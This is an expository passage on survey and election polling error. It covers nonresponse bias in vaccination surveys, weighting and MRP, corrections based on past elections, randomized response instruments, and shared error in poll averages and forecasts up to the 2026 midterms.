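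Reinhart and Tibshirani also doubt that all of the error in the estimated level of vaccination came from who took part. The Facebook survey and Household Pulse asked people directly whether they had been vaccinated. Axios-Ipsos asked whether they personally knew anyone who had been, with "Yes, I have received the vaccine" as one possible answer. An unvaccinated person who was embarrassed to say no could instead say they knew a vaccinated relative. Reinhart and Tibshirani offer this as one possible explanation among many, since no one had tested the different wordings on the same population.

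Misreporting can also hide biased selection. In one of their examples, half the population is vaccinated, only vaccinated people take part, and half of them misread the question and say they are unvaccinated. The survey estimates 50%, which is correct. The data defect correlation calculated from that result is about zero, even though the selection is extremely biased.

False answers are unlikely to explain most of the 17 points, though. If the Facebook sample had been representative, more than one in three unvaccinated adults (17 points out of 47) would have had to say falsely that they were vaccinated. The sample also overrepresented people who had been to college, who made up 79% of respondents even after weighting, compared with 61% of adults. The cause makes no difference to coverage, because the interval is centred on the wrong value either way.

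### Did the survey get the trend right?

The survey's designers had advised researchers to focus on changes over time, because they expected errors in the level to stay roughly constant over short periods. But in the comparison by Yang and colleagues, the error for vaccination grew from about 5 points early in the campaign to nearly 16 points later. Bradley and colleagues found that both large surveys overestimated how fast vaccination rose.

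Reinhart and Tibshirani show that this can happen even if nobody's willingness to answer changes. Their model divides the population into two equal groups. People in the second group are half as likely to be vaccinated as people in the first and a quarter as likely to respond. If a share v of the first group is vaccinated, the true rate in the population is the average of v and v/2, which is 0.75v. Four of every five respondents come from the first group, so the survey finds

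0.8 × v + 0.2 × v/2 = 0.9v

The survey's estimate is therefore always 1.2 times the truth. When 10% of people are vaccinated, the error is 2 points, and when 50% are vaccinated, it is 10 points. The data defect correlation triples over the same period, although the people who answer are as representative as before. Reinhart and Tibshirani conclude that a rising correlation does not prove that a survey is getting worse.

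They are right about that, but the model also confirms the criticism of the trend, because a survey that always reads 1.2 times the truth overstates every increase by 20%. The real survey did almost exactly this. Between 7 February and 15 May 2021, the share of vaccinated adults rose by 46 points in the official figures that Yang and colleagues used and by 56 points in the Facebook survey, or 21% more. (These official figures are higher than the one in Harvard Gazette's comparison, but the survey's largest error is similar in both.)

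Over 14 weeks, the excess averages about 0.7 points per week, and Yang and colleagues report a median error of 0.7 points in the weekly change. This error is small compared with the error in the level, so the effective sample size is much larger for the weekly change. The American survey had a median effective sample size of 10,113 people for the weekly change and 15 for the level. In India the figures were 1,922 and 2.

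Vaccination rose by about 3 or 4 points a week, but the margin of sampling error for the change between two random samples of 1,000 people is 4.4 points. In most weeks, even an accurate poll of that size could not have distinguished a normal increase from no increase. The Facebook survey could, which is the strongest evidence for its designers' view that it needed to be so large.

The survey's intervals for the weekly increase would still usually have missed the true value. For the change between two samples of 250,000, the simple formula gives a margin of about 0.3 points, less than half the typical error of 0.7 points. Because the errors mostly had the same sign, they would have built up when the weekly increases were added together.

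### Differences between states and between groups

The survey ranked states by vaccination rate much better than it estimated the level of vaccination, at least once rates differed between states. Bradley and colleagues measured the ranking on 27 March 2021 using Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of pairs of states in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. It was 0.26, so about 63% of pairs were in the right order, compared with 50% expected from guessing. For Household Pulse it was 0.21. The two surveys had a correlation of 0.49 with each other, higher than either had with the official figures, which suggests that they shared some biases.

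Reinhart and Tibshirani reply that March was an unusually hard time to rank states, because most adults were not yet eligible and true vaccination rates ranged only from about 20% to 40%. By early May, when every adult could get a vaccine and rates differed more between states, the correlation had risen to 0.8, meaning that 90% of pairs of states were in the right order.

They also simulated how many randomly chosen people a survey would need to rank the states equally well. On 27 March it would have needed nearly 4,000, and even a sample of 20,000 would have achieved a correlation of only about 0.5. By the summer it would have needed 15,000 to 20,000. These sample sizes are far above the 20 that Bradley and colleagues had given for estimating the level in an earlier version of their paper, and far below the 250,000 people who answered each week.

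Reinhart and Tibshirani also report that within nearly every state, the survey's estimates over time had a rank correlation above 0.8 with the official figures. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the share of people ever vaccinated can only go up. Any survey whose estimates also go up will put the weeks in nearly the right order, even if it badly overstates the increase. Their charts also show that the size of the survey's overestimate varied by state, which distorts comparisons between states.

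Official figures showed vaccination in the United States higher among women than men by a median of 7 points, and the Facebook survey showed a gap of 5. The survey overestimated vaccination among both sexes, but these errors largely cancelled out in the difference between them. The effective sample size for the gap was 1,999, compared with 7 for the overall rate in the same analysis. The survey correctly showed women ahead but understated the gap by more than a quarter. By the simple formula, the margin of sampling error for a difference between the sexes in a sample as large as the survey's is about 0.4 points, so an interval around its estimate of 5 points would have fallen well short of 7.

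## What weighting and modelling can repair

Pollsters rarely publish raw shares like the ones Meng and Chooi compared with election results. They first weight the sample so that its makeup matches known population totals, usually from a census. Weighting can remove all or part of a poll's bias, and sometimes it adds bias. The result depends on whether the people who answer resemble those who don't within each group used for weighting, which pollsters can't tell from the poll alone.

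### Weighting to known totals

Suppose graduates are half of the electorate, and 60% of them support a candidate, compared with 40% of everyone else, so her true support is 50%. If 1.5% of graduates and 1% of other voters answer a poll, graduates make up 60% of the respondents, and the raw result is 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 40 = 52%.

The pollster knows from the census that graduates should be half of the sample, so each graduate gets a weight of 0.5/0.6 = 0.83 and everyone else gets 0.5/0.4 = 1.25. The weighted result is 50% on average, whatever the sample size.

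This works because graduates who answer support her at the same rate as graduates who don't, and the same is true of other voters. Suppose instead that in both groups her opponent's supporters are a tenth less likely to answer than hers. She then has 62.5% among the graduates who answer and 42.6% among the other voters who answer. Weighting corrects the mix of the two groups, but her share in each is too high, so the weighted average is too high as well.

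| Who answers | Raw result | Weighted result |
|---|---|---|
| Graduates more often than others | 52.0% | 50.0% |
| The same, and her opponent's supporters less often in each group | 54.6% | 52.5% |
| The same, and her own supporters less often in each group | 49.4% | 47.5% |

In the last row, the surplus of graduates nearly offsets the shortage of her supporters. Weighting removes only the surplus, so the error grows from 0.6 to 2.5 points. Dominitz and Manski cite a 1998 analysis showing that conventional weighting can make bias worse in this way.

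Weighting assumes that within each group, or cell, the respondents' average answer equals, in expectation, the average for everyone in the cell (Ben-Michael, Feller and Hartman, 2021, *Multilevel calibration weighting for survey data*). Nonresponse that meets this condition is called ignorable.

The pollster cannot test the assumption from the sample. In the middle row of the table, the pollster sees 62.5% support among graduates and 42.6% among other voters. If those were the true shares and opinion had no effect on who answered, the data would look the same and 52.5% would be correct. More interviews would not show which case is true. *Countering Non-Ignorable Nonresponse in Survey Models with Randomized Response Instruments* (Bailey, 2025) gives a starker example. A survey may find 40% approval when the truth is 60% and approving people are reluctant to answer, or when the truth is 20%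 and they are eager to answer.

Smaller cells make the assumption more believable, because people who share many traits are more likely to think alike. But as cells get smaller, many soon have no respondents. Ben-Michael and colleagues considered eight traits, including education, race, age, party and region, in an October 2016 Pew poll of 2,062 people. These traits have 12,347 possible combinations, and the combinations with at least one respondent covered less than a quarter of the population.

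Many pollsters use raking, which adjusts the weights until the sample matches the population on each trait separately, but not necessarily on combinations of traits. A raked sample can have the right share of white voters, of Midwesterners and of people without degrees, and still have too few white Midwesterners without degrees. Poor adjustment for education, particularly among white voters, was a main cause of the state polling errors in 2016. Ben-Michael and colleagues propose weights that match each trait exactly and the combinations approximately.

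### What uneven weights cost

Meng extends his error formula to weighted polls. Let W be a person's weight. The weighted estimate is the population average of R × W × X divided by the average of R × W, so the earlier algebra works with R × W in place of R:

error = ρ_W × √((1 − f + CV²)/f) × σ

Here ρ_W is the correlation, across the whole population, between R × W and the answer. CV is the coefficient of variation of the weights, their standard deviation among respondents divided by their mean. If all the weights are equal, CV is zero and the formula is the same as before.

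Uneven weights increase the middle factor. In a poll of a small fraction of the population, they multiply it by √(1 + CV²), the square root of the design effect. With Marist's design effect of 1.82, the multiplier is 1.35, so weighting reduces the error only if it cuts the size of the correlation by more than 26%. The multiplier is larger for datasets that cover much of the population, and the same weights would give 1.62 for a register covering half of the voters.

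In the example with graduates, the weights are nearly equal and the multiplier is only about 1.02. Weighting reduces the correlation to zero on average when education alone affects who answers. It cuts the correlation by 47% when the opponent's supporters are reluctant to answer, and nearly quadruples it when the candidate's own supporters are reluctant.

The ideal weight is one divided by a person's probability of answering, which would make the correlation zero on average. But nobody knows these probabilities, and a small mistake in a tiny probability can produce an enormous weight. Analysts often trim the largest weights, which limits the noise but can let some bias back in. Meng sees no prospect that any of these methods will reduce the correlation to about 1/√N, the level of a random sample.

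### Coverage falls again at larger sample sizes

Any bias that remains after weighting stays fixed as the sample grows, so coverage still falls, but it starts to fall at a larger sample size. The table below applies the coverage formula to a race near 50% in which the raw sample has a 4-point bias. The weighted polls have Marist's design effect of 1.82, and their intervals account for it.

| Share of the bias removed | Bias left (points) | Coverage, 1,000 respondents | 10,000 | 100,000 |
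|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (unweighted) | 4.0 | 28% | 0% | 0% |
| Half | 2.0 | 84% | 16% | 0% |
| Three quarters | 1.0 | 92% | 68% | 0% |
| Nine tenths | 0.4 | 95% | 91% | 53% |

Weighting that removes nine tenths of the bias looks perfect in a poll of 1,000, but in a sample of 100,000 the interval misses the truth almost half the time. If weighting leaves a fraction k of the bias, the sample size at which coverage falls to any given level is multiplied by the design effect divided by k². With a design effect of about 1.75, halving the bias makes that sample size about seven times larger.

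### Multilevel regression and poststratification

Statistical models offer a way around empty cells. Multilevel regression and poststratification, or MRP, has two steps, which *Bounding MrP* (2026) sets out. The analyst first fits a multilevel model to the survey and uses it to predict support in every cell, including cells with no respondents. The analyst then averages the predictions, weighting each cell by its share of the population in the census:

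estimate = sum over cells of (population share of the cell × predicted support in the cell)

As in Kim's experiment, the model reduces chance error by estimating each cell partly from similar cells, but it uses data only from people who responded. If supporters of one candidate are reluctant to answer in every cell, every cell's prediction is wrong, and weighting by correct census shares cannot fix the errors.

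MRP estimates can be far off even with a large sample. *Correcting for Differential Nonresponse Using Past Election Data* (Metrick and Wang, 2026) applied MRP to the Cooperative Election Study, using only respondents with a voting record who had chosen one of the two main presidential candidates. For 2024, there were 22,061 such respondents and 120 cells in each of 436 congressional districts, or 52,320 cells in all. The estimates put the Republican share of the two-party vote 16 to 18 points too low on average in both 2020 and 2024. In 2024, the actual share was above the 95% band in almost every district. The error was larger in more Republican districts. Based on the paper's fitted line, the estimate was about 11 points too low where Republicans won 30% of the vote and about 25 points too low where they won 70%.

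The bands missed because they measured only uncertainty about how respondents would vote. The survey-only turnout model that Niitsoo and colleagues simulated failed for the same reason. Borrowing between groups can make coverage worse. With 100 respondents, the multilevel model that Kim tested roughly halved the typical error due to chance, so any remaining bias became about twice as large relative to that error.

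MRP need not do this badly in every poll. Metrick and Wang left the survey's own weights out of the model, and they estimate that those weights account for about 62% of the difference in response between Republican and Democratic voters on the log-odds scale. (The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen.) In 2020, a Republican voter's odds of appearing in the sample were about 0.6 times a Democratic voter's, which would put a Republican candidate in a tied district at 37.5%. Removing 62% of that gap would raise the estimate to about 45%, still 5 points too low. Even this may be optimistic if, as Chooi reports, the survey's 2024 weights use the election result.

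### Borrowing the bias from an earlier election

Election results reveal the bias of past polls. Meng suggested in 2018 that the correlations observed in 2016 could serve as a starting guess for 2020. Isakov and Kuriwaki tried this in 12 battleground states just before the 2020 election, in *Towards Principled Unskewing* (2020). They assumed that the nonresponse bias related to supporting Trump was as large as in 2016, that pollsters' weights had not become much better at removing it, and that turnout was similar. Because pollsters often do not release their weights, Isakov and Kuriwaki approximated them in two ways.

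Their models moved Trump's two-party share up by about a point in the median battleground state and doubled the uncertainty. Coronell Uribe (2020), in *Harvard Researchers Warn 2016 Polling Mistakes Serve as a 'Cautionary Tale'*, gives the shift as 0.8 points. Kuriwaki told her that 2016 polls had made similar errors for other Republican candidates, which suggested a problem with the samples rather than voters lying about Trump. That made it more plausible that the bias would return.

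AAPOR (2022) reported that the polls again overstated Biden's support relative to Trump's. *Why Do Polls Fail?* (2021) puts the average error in the margin over the last two weeks at 3.9 points for national polls and 4.3 for state polls. An error of 4.3 points in the margin is about 2 points in one candidate's share, so the correction was in the right direction but only about half as large as the error.

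Chooi applied a simpler version to the 2024 Cooperative Election Study. The estimator solves Meng's formula for the error, using the average correlation from the 2016 survey, and subtracts that error from the raw share:

corrected share = raw share − ρ₂₀₁₆ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Before an election, nobody knows how many people will vote, so Chooi estimates f from each state's 2024 voting-eligible population and its 2016 turnout. He takes the standard deviation σ from the 2024 sample. With 2,503 respondents in Pennsylvania and a 2016 correlation of −0.0045, the correction adds about 11 points to Trump's share there. Across the states, it cuts the root mean squared error of his share from 13 points to 5.

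The survey's own weights left an error of 9 points. Chooi's estimator, which did not use the 2024 result, probably did better because it also corrected for respondents who named neither main candidate. Weighting leaves these respondents in the denominator. The 2016 correlation included the effect of similar answers, so the estimator adds back some of the votes missing from their answers.

The error remaining after correction is as large as that of a simple random sample of 100 people. In Texas the standard error was less than a percentage point, so the usual interval around the corrected share would still be far too narrow.

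The method depends on the bias repeating. Chooi attributes the improvement to the correlations being similar in the two elections and warns that they may shift, especially if the survey changes how it selects people. Among confirmed voters, the average correlation was −0.0045 in 2016 and −0.0030 in 2024. A difference of that size would put a corrected Pennsylvania estimate off by more than 3 points.

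Suppose a poll's bias averages zero over many elections, with standard deviation s, and the biases in consecutive elections have correlation r. Subtracting the previous election's bias from the current estimate leaves an error with variance 2s²(1 − r). This is smaller than s², the variance without the correction, only if r is above one half. Subtracting r times the previous bias is safer, because the variance is then s²(1 − r²), which is never larger than s². But estimating r takes many elections, and pollsters change their methods between them.

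Correcting polls for the bias seen in past elections has a mixed record. *Polling bias and undecided voter allocations* (2017) found much more bias in 2016 than in the presidential elections of 2004 to 2012, partly because so many voters were undecided. A correction based on 2012 would therefore have missed most of it. Polls overstated the Democrat in 2016, 2020 and 2024. But in the 2026 midterms, national House polls understated the Democrats' lead by about 5 points, and a correction based on 2024 would have made that error larger.

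Metrick and Wang tested the transfer more fully by fitting a correction to the 2020 results and applying it unchanged to 2024. Part of the correction shifts the odds. If supporters of one party answer at a constant fraction of the other party's rate, their odds in the sample are the true odds times that fraction, so dividing by the fraction recovers the true odds. In the earlier example, the opponent's supporters answered a tenth less often, so multiplying the candidate's odds by 0.9 would turn her 62.5% among graduates back into 60%. The correction also spreads the district estimates apart, because the multilevel model had pulled them too close together.

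The corrected 95% bands contained the 2024 result in 98.2% of districts, compared with 91.5% for a correction that shifted and stretched the percentages without converting them to odds. A 1.7-point shift specific to 2024 remained, but it did little harm to coverage because the districts had a median of 50 respondents, which made the bands wide. A national estimate from all 22,061 respondents has a standard error of about a third of a point by the simple formula. A bias of 1.7 points is about five times that, so the usual interval would almost never contain the truth.

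### Measuring the bias by design

Bailey argues that pollsters should collect data on nonresponse during the poll instead of assuming that it is ignorable. His main tool is a randomized response instrument, which the pollster assigns at random to change how many people answer without changing their opinions. For example, in 2022 the New York Times and Siena College offered a $30 payment to a random group of people in Wisconsin.

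Because people are randomly assigned to the standard approach or to a payment for answering, true support is the same in both groups. Suppose it is 50%, and that the odds of answering are 0.6 times as high for a candidate's supporters as for her opponents. If the standard approach gets answers from 30% of opponents, it gets them from about 20% of supporters, and the poll puts her at 41%. If the payment raises the opponents' response rate to 80%, about 71% of supporters answer, and the poll puts her at 47%. A pollster can tell from the difference between the two results that her supporters are less willing to answer.

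It also lets the pollster calculate the true share. For each group, the pollster knows the fraction of people contacted who answered and supported her, and the fraction who answered and opposed her. These four numbers determine four unknowns: her true support, the effect of opinion on answering, and the baseline response rate in each group.

The calculation assumes that the payment has the same effect on supporters and opponents, measured on the log-odds scale. If it attracted mainly her supporters, the model would wrongly imply that ordinary polls understate her support. The method also needs large changes in the response rate. In the same example, raising the opponents' rate from 1% to 2% would move the poll result only from 37.6% to 37.7%, a change too small to detect with an ordinary sample. This seriously limits the method for telephone polls, where about 1% of people answer.

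Bailey tried the approach on a March 2019 Ipsos survey of people from an online panel. The 1,805 people in the control group got political questions as usual, and 61% answered the question about voting. The 1,768 people in the other group could choose to discuss politics, sports, movies or health, and only 22% chose politics and answered.

The corrected estimate of Trump's national approval hardly differed from the weighted one, but among white Midwesterners it was 58%, compared with 43% after ordinary weighting. No official count exists to show which figure was closer to the truth. The correction lowered the share of adults "absolutely certain" to vote from 75% to about 57%, which Bailey considers closer to typical midterm turnout. Ordinary weighting may also overstate partisan differences, since it put strong approval of Trump among white Republicans at 49%, while the corrected estimate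 was 34%.

The corrected estimates had wider confidence intervals, and Bailey notes that smaller samples or weaker instruments would widen them further. The experiment also measured reluctance only among people who had already joined the panel, so it could not show how they differed from people who had refused to join.

In his 2024 book, *Polling at a Crossroads*, Bailey proposes that pollsters first randomize an instrument and use it to look for nonresponse related to the answers, then use a selection model if they find any and keep ordinary weights otherwise. Many questions may need no correction. Lafférs (2026), in *Correcting for Nonignorable Nonresponse Bias in Ordinal Observational Survey Data*, found that correcting the American National Election Studies mattered for a few attitudes but had a negligible effect for most.

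Records of repeated contact attempts can also provide evidence about nonresponse bias. Li, Ying and colleagues (2025) studied a postal survey about the 2020 election with a 48% response rate in *Correcting nonignorable nonresponse bias in turnout estimation using callback data*. After weighting, more than 85% of respondents said they had voted, compared with an official turnout of 66.4%. Reported turnout was 87.9% among people who answered the first mailing and 81.9% among those who answered only after a reminder. Turnout among people who never answered must have been about 42% to match the official figure, so treating them like late respondents would have left most of the bias.

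Li and colleagues instead assume that voting has the same effect on the odds of answering at both attempts. With census data on the population, this assumption is enough to estimate turnout, and their estimates came very close to the official figure. They acknowledge that the assumption cannot be tested with the survey data.

*Selection in Surveys*, by Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues, examines a survey of labour market conditions that offered randomly assigned payments for taking part and could be checked against administrative records for the whole population. Participants differed greatly from non-participants even after adjustment for observable traits. Existing methods for correcting the bias gave either very wide ranges or estimates far from the truth. Payments and reminder emails changed the mix of participants in opposite directions, so a single scale of reluctance could not describe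 who took part. A model that allowed for two kinds of reluctance gave narrower ranges that were closer to the truth.

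## Combining polls into a forecast

Averaging polls also enlarges the sample. Twenty polls of 1,000 people contain 20,000 answers, and an analyst who treats them as one sample gets a margin of sampling error of 0.7 points, compared with 3.1 for each poll alone. Forecasters then turn the average into a candidate's chance of winning. An average is usually more accurate than a single poll, but polls share some of their error, and averaging does not reduce the shared part.

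### Three sources of error in an average

A pre-election poll's error has two parts besides sampling error. Pollster error comes from one company's methods, such as its panel, its weights or its rule for identifying likely voters. Forecasters call it a house effect. Shared polling error is an error in the same direction across most polls of one election. Each poll's result is then

estimate = true support + shared error + pollster error + sampling error

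Suppose 20 companies each interview 1,000 people about a close race. The sampling error in each poll has a standard deviation of 1.58 points. Let the pollster error have a standard deviation of 1.5 points and the shared error one of 2 points, with both averaging zero over many elections. The sampling errors of the 20 polls are independent of one another, and so are the pollster errors, so averaging 20 polls divides the variance of each by 20. The shared error is the same in every poll, so it passes into the average unchanged:

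variance of the average = 2² + 1.5²/20 + 1.58²/20 = 4 + 0.11 + 0.13 = 4.24

The square root is 2.06 points. An analyst who pools the answers counts only the last term and reports an interval of ±0.7 points, which contains the true value about 26% of the time.

Suppose the average puts a candidate at 51% of the two-party vote. She loses only if the average overstates her support by more than 1 point. If sampling error were the only error, 1 point would be 2.8 standard deviations, and her chance of winning would be 99.8%. With all three errors, 1 point is about half a standard deviation, and her chance is 69%. The table repeats the calculation for other numbers of polls.

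| Polls averaged | Pooled margin (points) | Actual standard deviation of the error (points) | Coverage of the pooled interval | Chance of winning, sampling error only | Chance of winning, all three errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 71% | 74% | 63% |
| 5 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 47% | 92% | 67% |
| 20 | 0.7 | 2.1 | 26% | 99.8% | 69% |
| 100 | 0.3 | 2.0 | 12% | over 99.99% | 69% |

The first five polls reduce the error noticeably, and the next 95 hardly change it. By the effective sample size formula, the 20,000 answers give as much information as a simple random sample of 590 people, and adding more polls can't raise that number above 625.

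A more careful analyst might ignore the stated margins and measure how much the 20 polls differ from one another. Their spread reflects both sampling error and pollster error, and the interval widens to about ±1 point. It still contains the true value only 36% of the time, because a shared error moves all the polls together without adding to their spread. *Polling bias and undecided voter allocations* similarly notes that an analyst can hardly isolate a bias present in every poll without outside information.

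The calculation also assumes 20 different companies. If five companies took four polls each, the pollster error in the average would be 0.67 points instead of 0.34, because errors caused by a company's habits do not average out over its own polls.

Undecided voters can cause a shared error even when every sample is good. In the last week of the 2016 campaign, 5.1% of respondents in national polls were undecided, compared with 2.7% to 3.9% in the three previous presidential elections. Most analysts split undecided voters evenly between the candidates or in proportion to each candidate's support. If 70% of that 5.1% had chosen one candidate, an even split would have understated that candidate's share by 1 point in every poll.

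### How often polls have missed

*Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls*, by Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues, is the largest test of the three-part picture. It compares 4,221 polls from the last three weeks of campaigns with the results of 608 American state-level elections between 1998 and 2014. The root mean squared error was about 3.5 points in one party's share, roughly twice what the stated margins implied. The error was 2.5 points for presidential polls, 3.7 for Senate races and 3.9 for governors' races. Simple random samples of the same sizes would have had errors of about 2 points.

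Across all the elections the errors centred on zero, so the polls had no lasting lean toward either party. To find out whether polls erred independently or whether polls of the same election tended to miss in the same direction, Shirani-Mehr and colleagues fitted a model in which each poll result varies around the election result plus a bias shared by all polls of that election. The remaining variance is the sampling variance plus an extra amount, which includes pollster error because the model has no term for individual polling companies.

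The shared bias averaged 2.1 points in size for Senate races, 2.3 for governors' races and 1.2 for presidential races. For comparison, the shared error in the example, with a standard deviation of 2 points, averages 1.6 points in size. When the researchers ran the same model on simulated polls with no bias, it estimated a shared bias of only 0.2 points, so the method itself adds little. They also simulated unbiased polls with twice the usual variance. The averages of those polls were still much closer to the election results than the averages of the real polls, particularly in Senate and governors' races.

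Changing opinions don't seem to explain the error, because polls taken a month before the election missed by about as much as polls taken a week before. The shared bias showed no clear trend over time, although response rates were falling steeply. Within a state, the biases in races for different offices were correlated at 0.39 to 0.50. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues suggest that pollsters have trouble reaching the same groups, use similar rules to decide who will vote and correct their samples in similar ways.

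Tierney and Volfovsky (2023), in *Bias and Excess Variance in Election Polling*, argue that such estimates of bias are somewhat too large. The earlier model lets the gap between polls and result change only in a straight line over time, so it can count a real shift in opinion as polling error. In some states, the candidate whom the polls appeared to favour depended on how many days of polling the analyst included. Tierney and Volfovsky's model instead lets opinion vary from day to day, ending at the election result. Their estimates of bias are about 10% smaller for presidential races and 25% smaller for Senate races. A 25% cut would still leave a shared bias of about 1.6 points in Senate races. They also find that polls overstated support for the Democrats by about 2 points in the 2016 and 2020 presidential elections.

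German polls have a similar record. Schnell and Noack (2014), in *The Accuracy of Pre-Election Polling of German General Elections*, collected 232 polls published in the month before general elections between 1957 and 2013. Only 69% of the 95% intervals contained the party's result. For the FDP, a small liberal party, 44% missed. Even after the intervals were widened by a factor of 1.4 to allow for complex sampling and interviewer effects, between 9% and 28% missed, depending on the party. In 2005 every poll got the Christian Democrats' share wrong, many by about 7 points, which is consistent with a large shared error. Polls taken closer to the election were no more accurate than those taken a few weeks earlier, and accuracy did not improve over the 56 years.

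Aditya Kotak, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, and Don Moore, a psychologist there, examined 1,400 polls of American general and primary elections in 2008, 2012 and 2016. They reported in Quartz's *Polls are overconfident, just like people* that even for polls taken immediately before the vote, fewer than 70% of the 95% intervals contained the result. Laura Counts adds in a university account that a week before the election, pollsters would have to double their margins for 95% of the intervals to contain the result. The share was probably higher for general elections alone, because voters in primaries often choose late.

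| Polls | Coverage of the usual 95% interval |
|---|---|
| US presidential, by state, 1998–2014 (Shirani-Mehr and colleagues) | 88% |
| US governors, 1998–2014 (Shirani-Mehr and colleagues) | 74% |
| US Senate, 1998–2014 (Shirani-Mehr and colleagues) | 73% |
| US general elections, 1998–2025 (Morris) | 77% |
| German general elections, 1957–2013 (Schnell and Noack) | 69% |
| US general and primary elections, 2008–2016 (Quartz) | under 70% |

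The figure for 1998–2025 corresponds to the 23% of misses that G. Elliott Morris found. The three-part example gives 71% coverage for a single poll of 1,000, so its assumptions are about right for most of these elections and too pessimistic for presidential ones.

The advice to double a poll's margin of error comes from results like these. In the example, the total error of a poll of 1,000 is 1.9 times its sampling error, so doubling works well. For a poll of 10,000 the factor is 5.1, and for the average of 20 polls it is 5.8. A reader of the blog post *Survey Statistics* (2026) objected to the doubling rule because bias does not shrink with the sample. Gelman, one of the researchers behind the rule, agreed that it was a convenient summary of their data but a poor general principle. Another commenter reported that in 6,375 polls of Senate elections from 1990 to 2022, errors had become smaller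 but more uniform. If so, single polls have improved, but averaging them now removes a smaller share of their error.

### Shared error in forecast models

A forecaster who knows about shared error can include it in the model. *Efficient scenario analysis in real-time Bayesian election forecasting via sequential meta-posterior sampling* (Han, Gelman and Vehtari, 2026) describes how *The Economist*'s 2020 and 2024 forecasts did this.

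The model treats the number of respondents who favour the Democrat in each poll as a random draw, which accounts for sampling error. The draw depends on an underlying level of support, which the model builds on the log-odds scale. It starts with actual opinion in the state, which drifts during the campaign, and adds a polling error common to all polls of that state. It also adds effects for the polling company, the interview method and the population sampled, such as registered or likely voters. Forecasters assume in advance that each error follows a bell curve centred on zero, and the polls then narrow down the company effects.

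Polling errors are correlated across states, so if polls overstate the Democrat in Michigan, they probably overstate her in Wisconsin too. This correlation greatly affects the national forecast. Suppose a candidate is at 51% in seven states and has a 69% chance of winning each, as in the example.

| Outcome | Errors independent between states | Same error in every state |
|---|---|---|
| Wins all seven | 7% | 69% |
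| Wins at least four | 86% | 69% |
| Loses all seven | 0.03% | 31% |

Real errors lie between the two columns. A model that assumes independent errors makes a sweep by either side look almost impossible and the favourite look too safe. The day before the 2016 election, the *New York Times* gave Hillary Clinton an 85% chance of winning. Trump beat the forecasts by only about 2 points, but in many places at once, and he won nearly all the important swing states.

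*The Economist*'s forecasters set the correlations between states partly by judgement. They gave a weight of 0.75 to how similar states are in their voters and past elections, and 0.25 to a correlation that is the same for all states. When Han and colleagues varied the first weight between 0.51 and 0.99, the spread of possible electoral vote totals changed noticeably.

Adding a shared error widens the forecast but doesn't reveal which way the polls are wrong. Han and colleagues simulated an industry-wide polling failure using the 2016 polls available 14 days before the election. They left the polls unchanged but moved the assumed centre of the shared error away from zero by three quarters of a standard deviation, or about 1 point in a tied race. When they assumed a bias toward the Democrats, the Democratic forecasts for Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin all fell, shifting enough electoral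 votes to change the overall probability of winning. They conclude that a figure such as an 80% chance of victory depends heavily on an assumption that can't be checked against polls from the current election.

The model also corrected some states more than others, even though the simulated bias was the same everywhere. It had no direct information about the polling error, so the size of each state's shift depended on what economic conditions and past elections predicted for that state.

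Forecasters also use judgement to decide how wide to make the shared error. For the 2020 election, *The Economist*'s forecasters allowed the polls to misstate Joe Biden's support by about 3 points in either direction, according to Gelman. They forecast that Biden would win between 51.5% and 57.3% of the popular vote, and he won 52%, just inside that range. In Michigan and Wisconsin they forecast 54%, and he won 51%.

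### The 2024 election

*Post-2024 U.S. Presidential Election Analysis of Election and Poll Data* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares late polls in 44 states with the results. A simple average of the polls put Kamala Harris ahead in Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, but she lost all three and the other four battleground states. In all 11 states compared in detail, the average overstated her share of the two-party vote, by amounts ranging from half a point in Georgia to 3.3 points in Florida, with a mean of 1.6 points. If the errors had been independent and equally likely to go either way, all 11 would have had the same sign only about once in 1,000 elections. An error of 1.6 points is ordinary if the shared error has a standard deviation of 2 points, but it was enough to reverse the leader in three close states.

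Zheng and colleagues also made a forecast that corrects the 2024 polls for each state's average polling bias in 2016 and 2020. It predicted the correct winner in all 44 states. They then used the bootstrap to estimate the chance that each prediction was wrong. This standard method recomputes a prediction on many artificial versions of the data and measures how much it varies. The estimated chance of a wrong prediction was below 0.01% for nine of the 11 states, including Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin.

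No one could have been that sure of those states a week before the election. The bootstrap standard errors were about a quarter of a point of vote share in most of them. The forecast missed Harris's share by 1 point in Pennsylvania, or about 4 standard errors, and by 2.6 points in Wisconsin, or nearly 10. The usual 95% interval would have contained the result in only about two of the 11 states. The forecast still called the winners correctly because its errors in the closest states overstated Trump's lead.

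The overconfidence arose because Zheng and colleagues removed the estimated bias and then dropped the average of the remaining errors. They reasoned that errors with mean zero would average out across many polls. Sampling error and pollster error do, but a new error shared by the polls in 2024 would not. They recognised that the bootstrap figures were implausible and replaced them with conformal estimates, which use errors from an earlier election. The estimated chance of a wrong call then rose to about 49% in Pennsylvania and Michigan and 34% in Wisconsin.

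### The 2026 midterms

In November 2026 the shared error went the other way, and the polls understated Democrats overall for the first time since 2012. Morris found that Democrats' margins beat the polling averages from the last three weeks by 3.5 points, compared with a typical miss of 2.8 points since 1998. Only 2020, 1998 and 2016 had larger misses. The misses were similar across offices, at 3.3 points in Senate and House races and 3.2 in governors' races. Democrats beat their polls in 18 of 22 Senate races, including by almost 10 points in Georgia and about 9 in Texas and North Carolina.

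An error of 3.5 points on the lead is about 1.75 points in one candidate's share. That is less than one standard deviation of the shared error in the example, so the miss was unremarkable for a forecast that allowed for shared error. But it was far outside the ±0.7 points that an analyst would get by pooling 20 polls.

Early verdicts differed. Political Wire's *Polling Experts Hail 'Great Night'* (2026) quotes a Guardian report that experts were pleased with how well surveys had foreseen the Democratic wave. Rothschild (2026), in *Polls missed bigger on the midterms than in 2016*, put the miss on the national House vote at roughly 4 points, similar to the miss in 2020 and larger than the average misses of 2016 and 2024. Keeter (2026), in *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026*, found that the polls had the direction right but generally understated the Democrats' advantage. These accounts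 are compatible because the Democrat was already ahead in most races, so understating the Democrat's lead didn't change the predicted winner. Where a Republican led narrowly, the same error could make the predicted winner wrong. Stevenson (2026), in *Biggest polling misses of the 2026 midterm elections*, lists two races, for Texas governor and South Carolina senator, in which the final polling average had the wrong candidate ahead.

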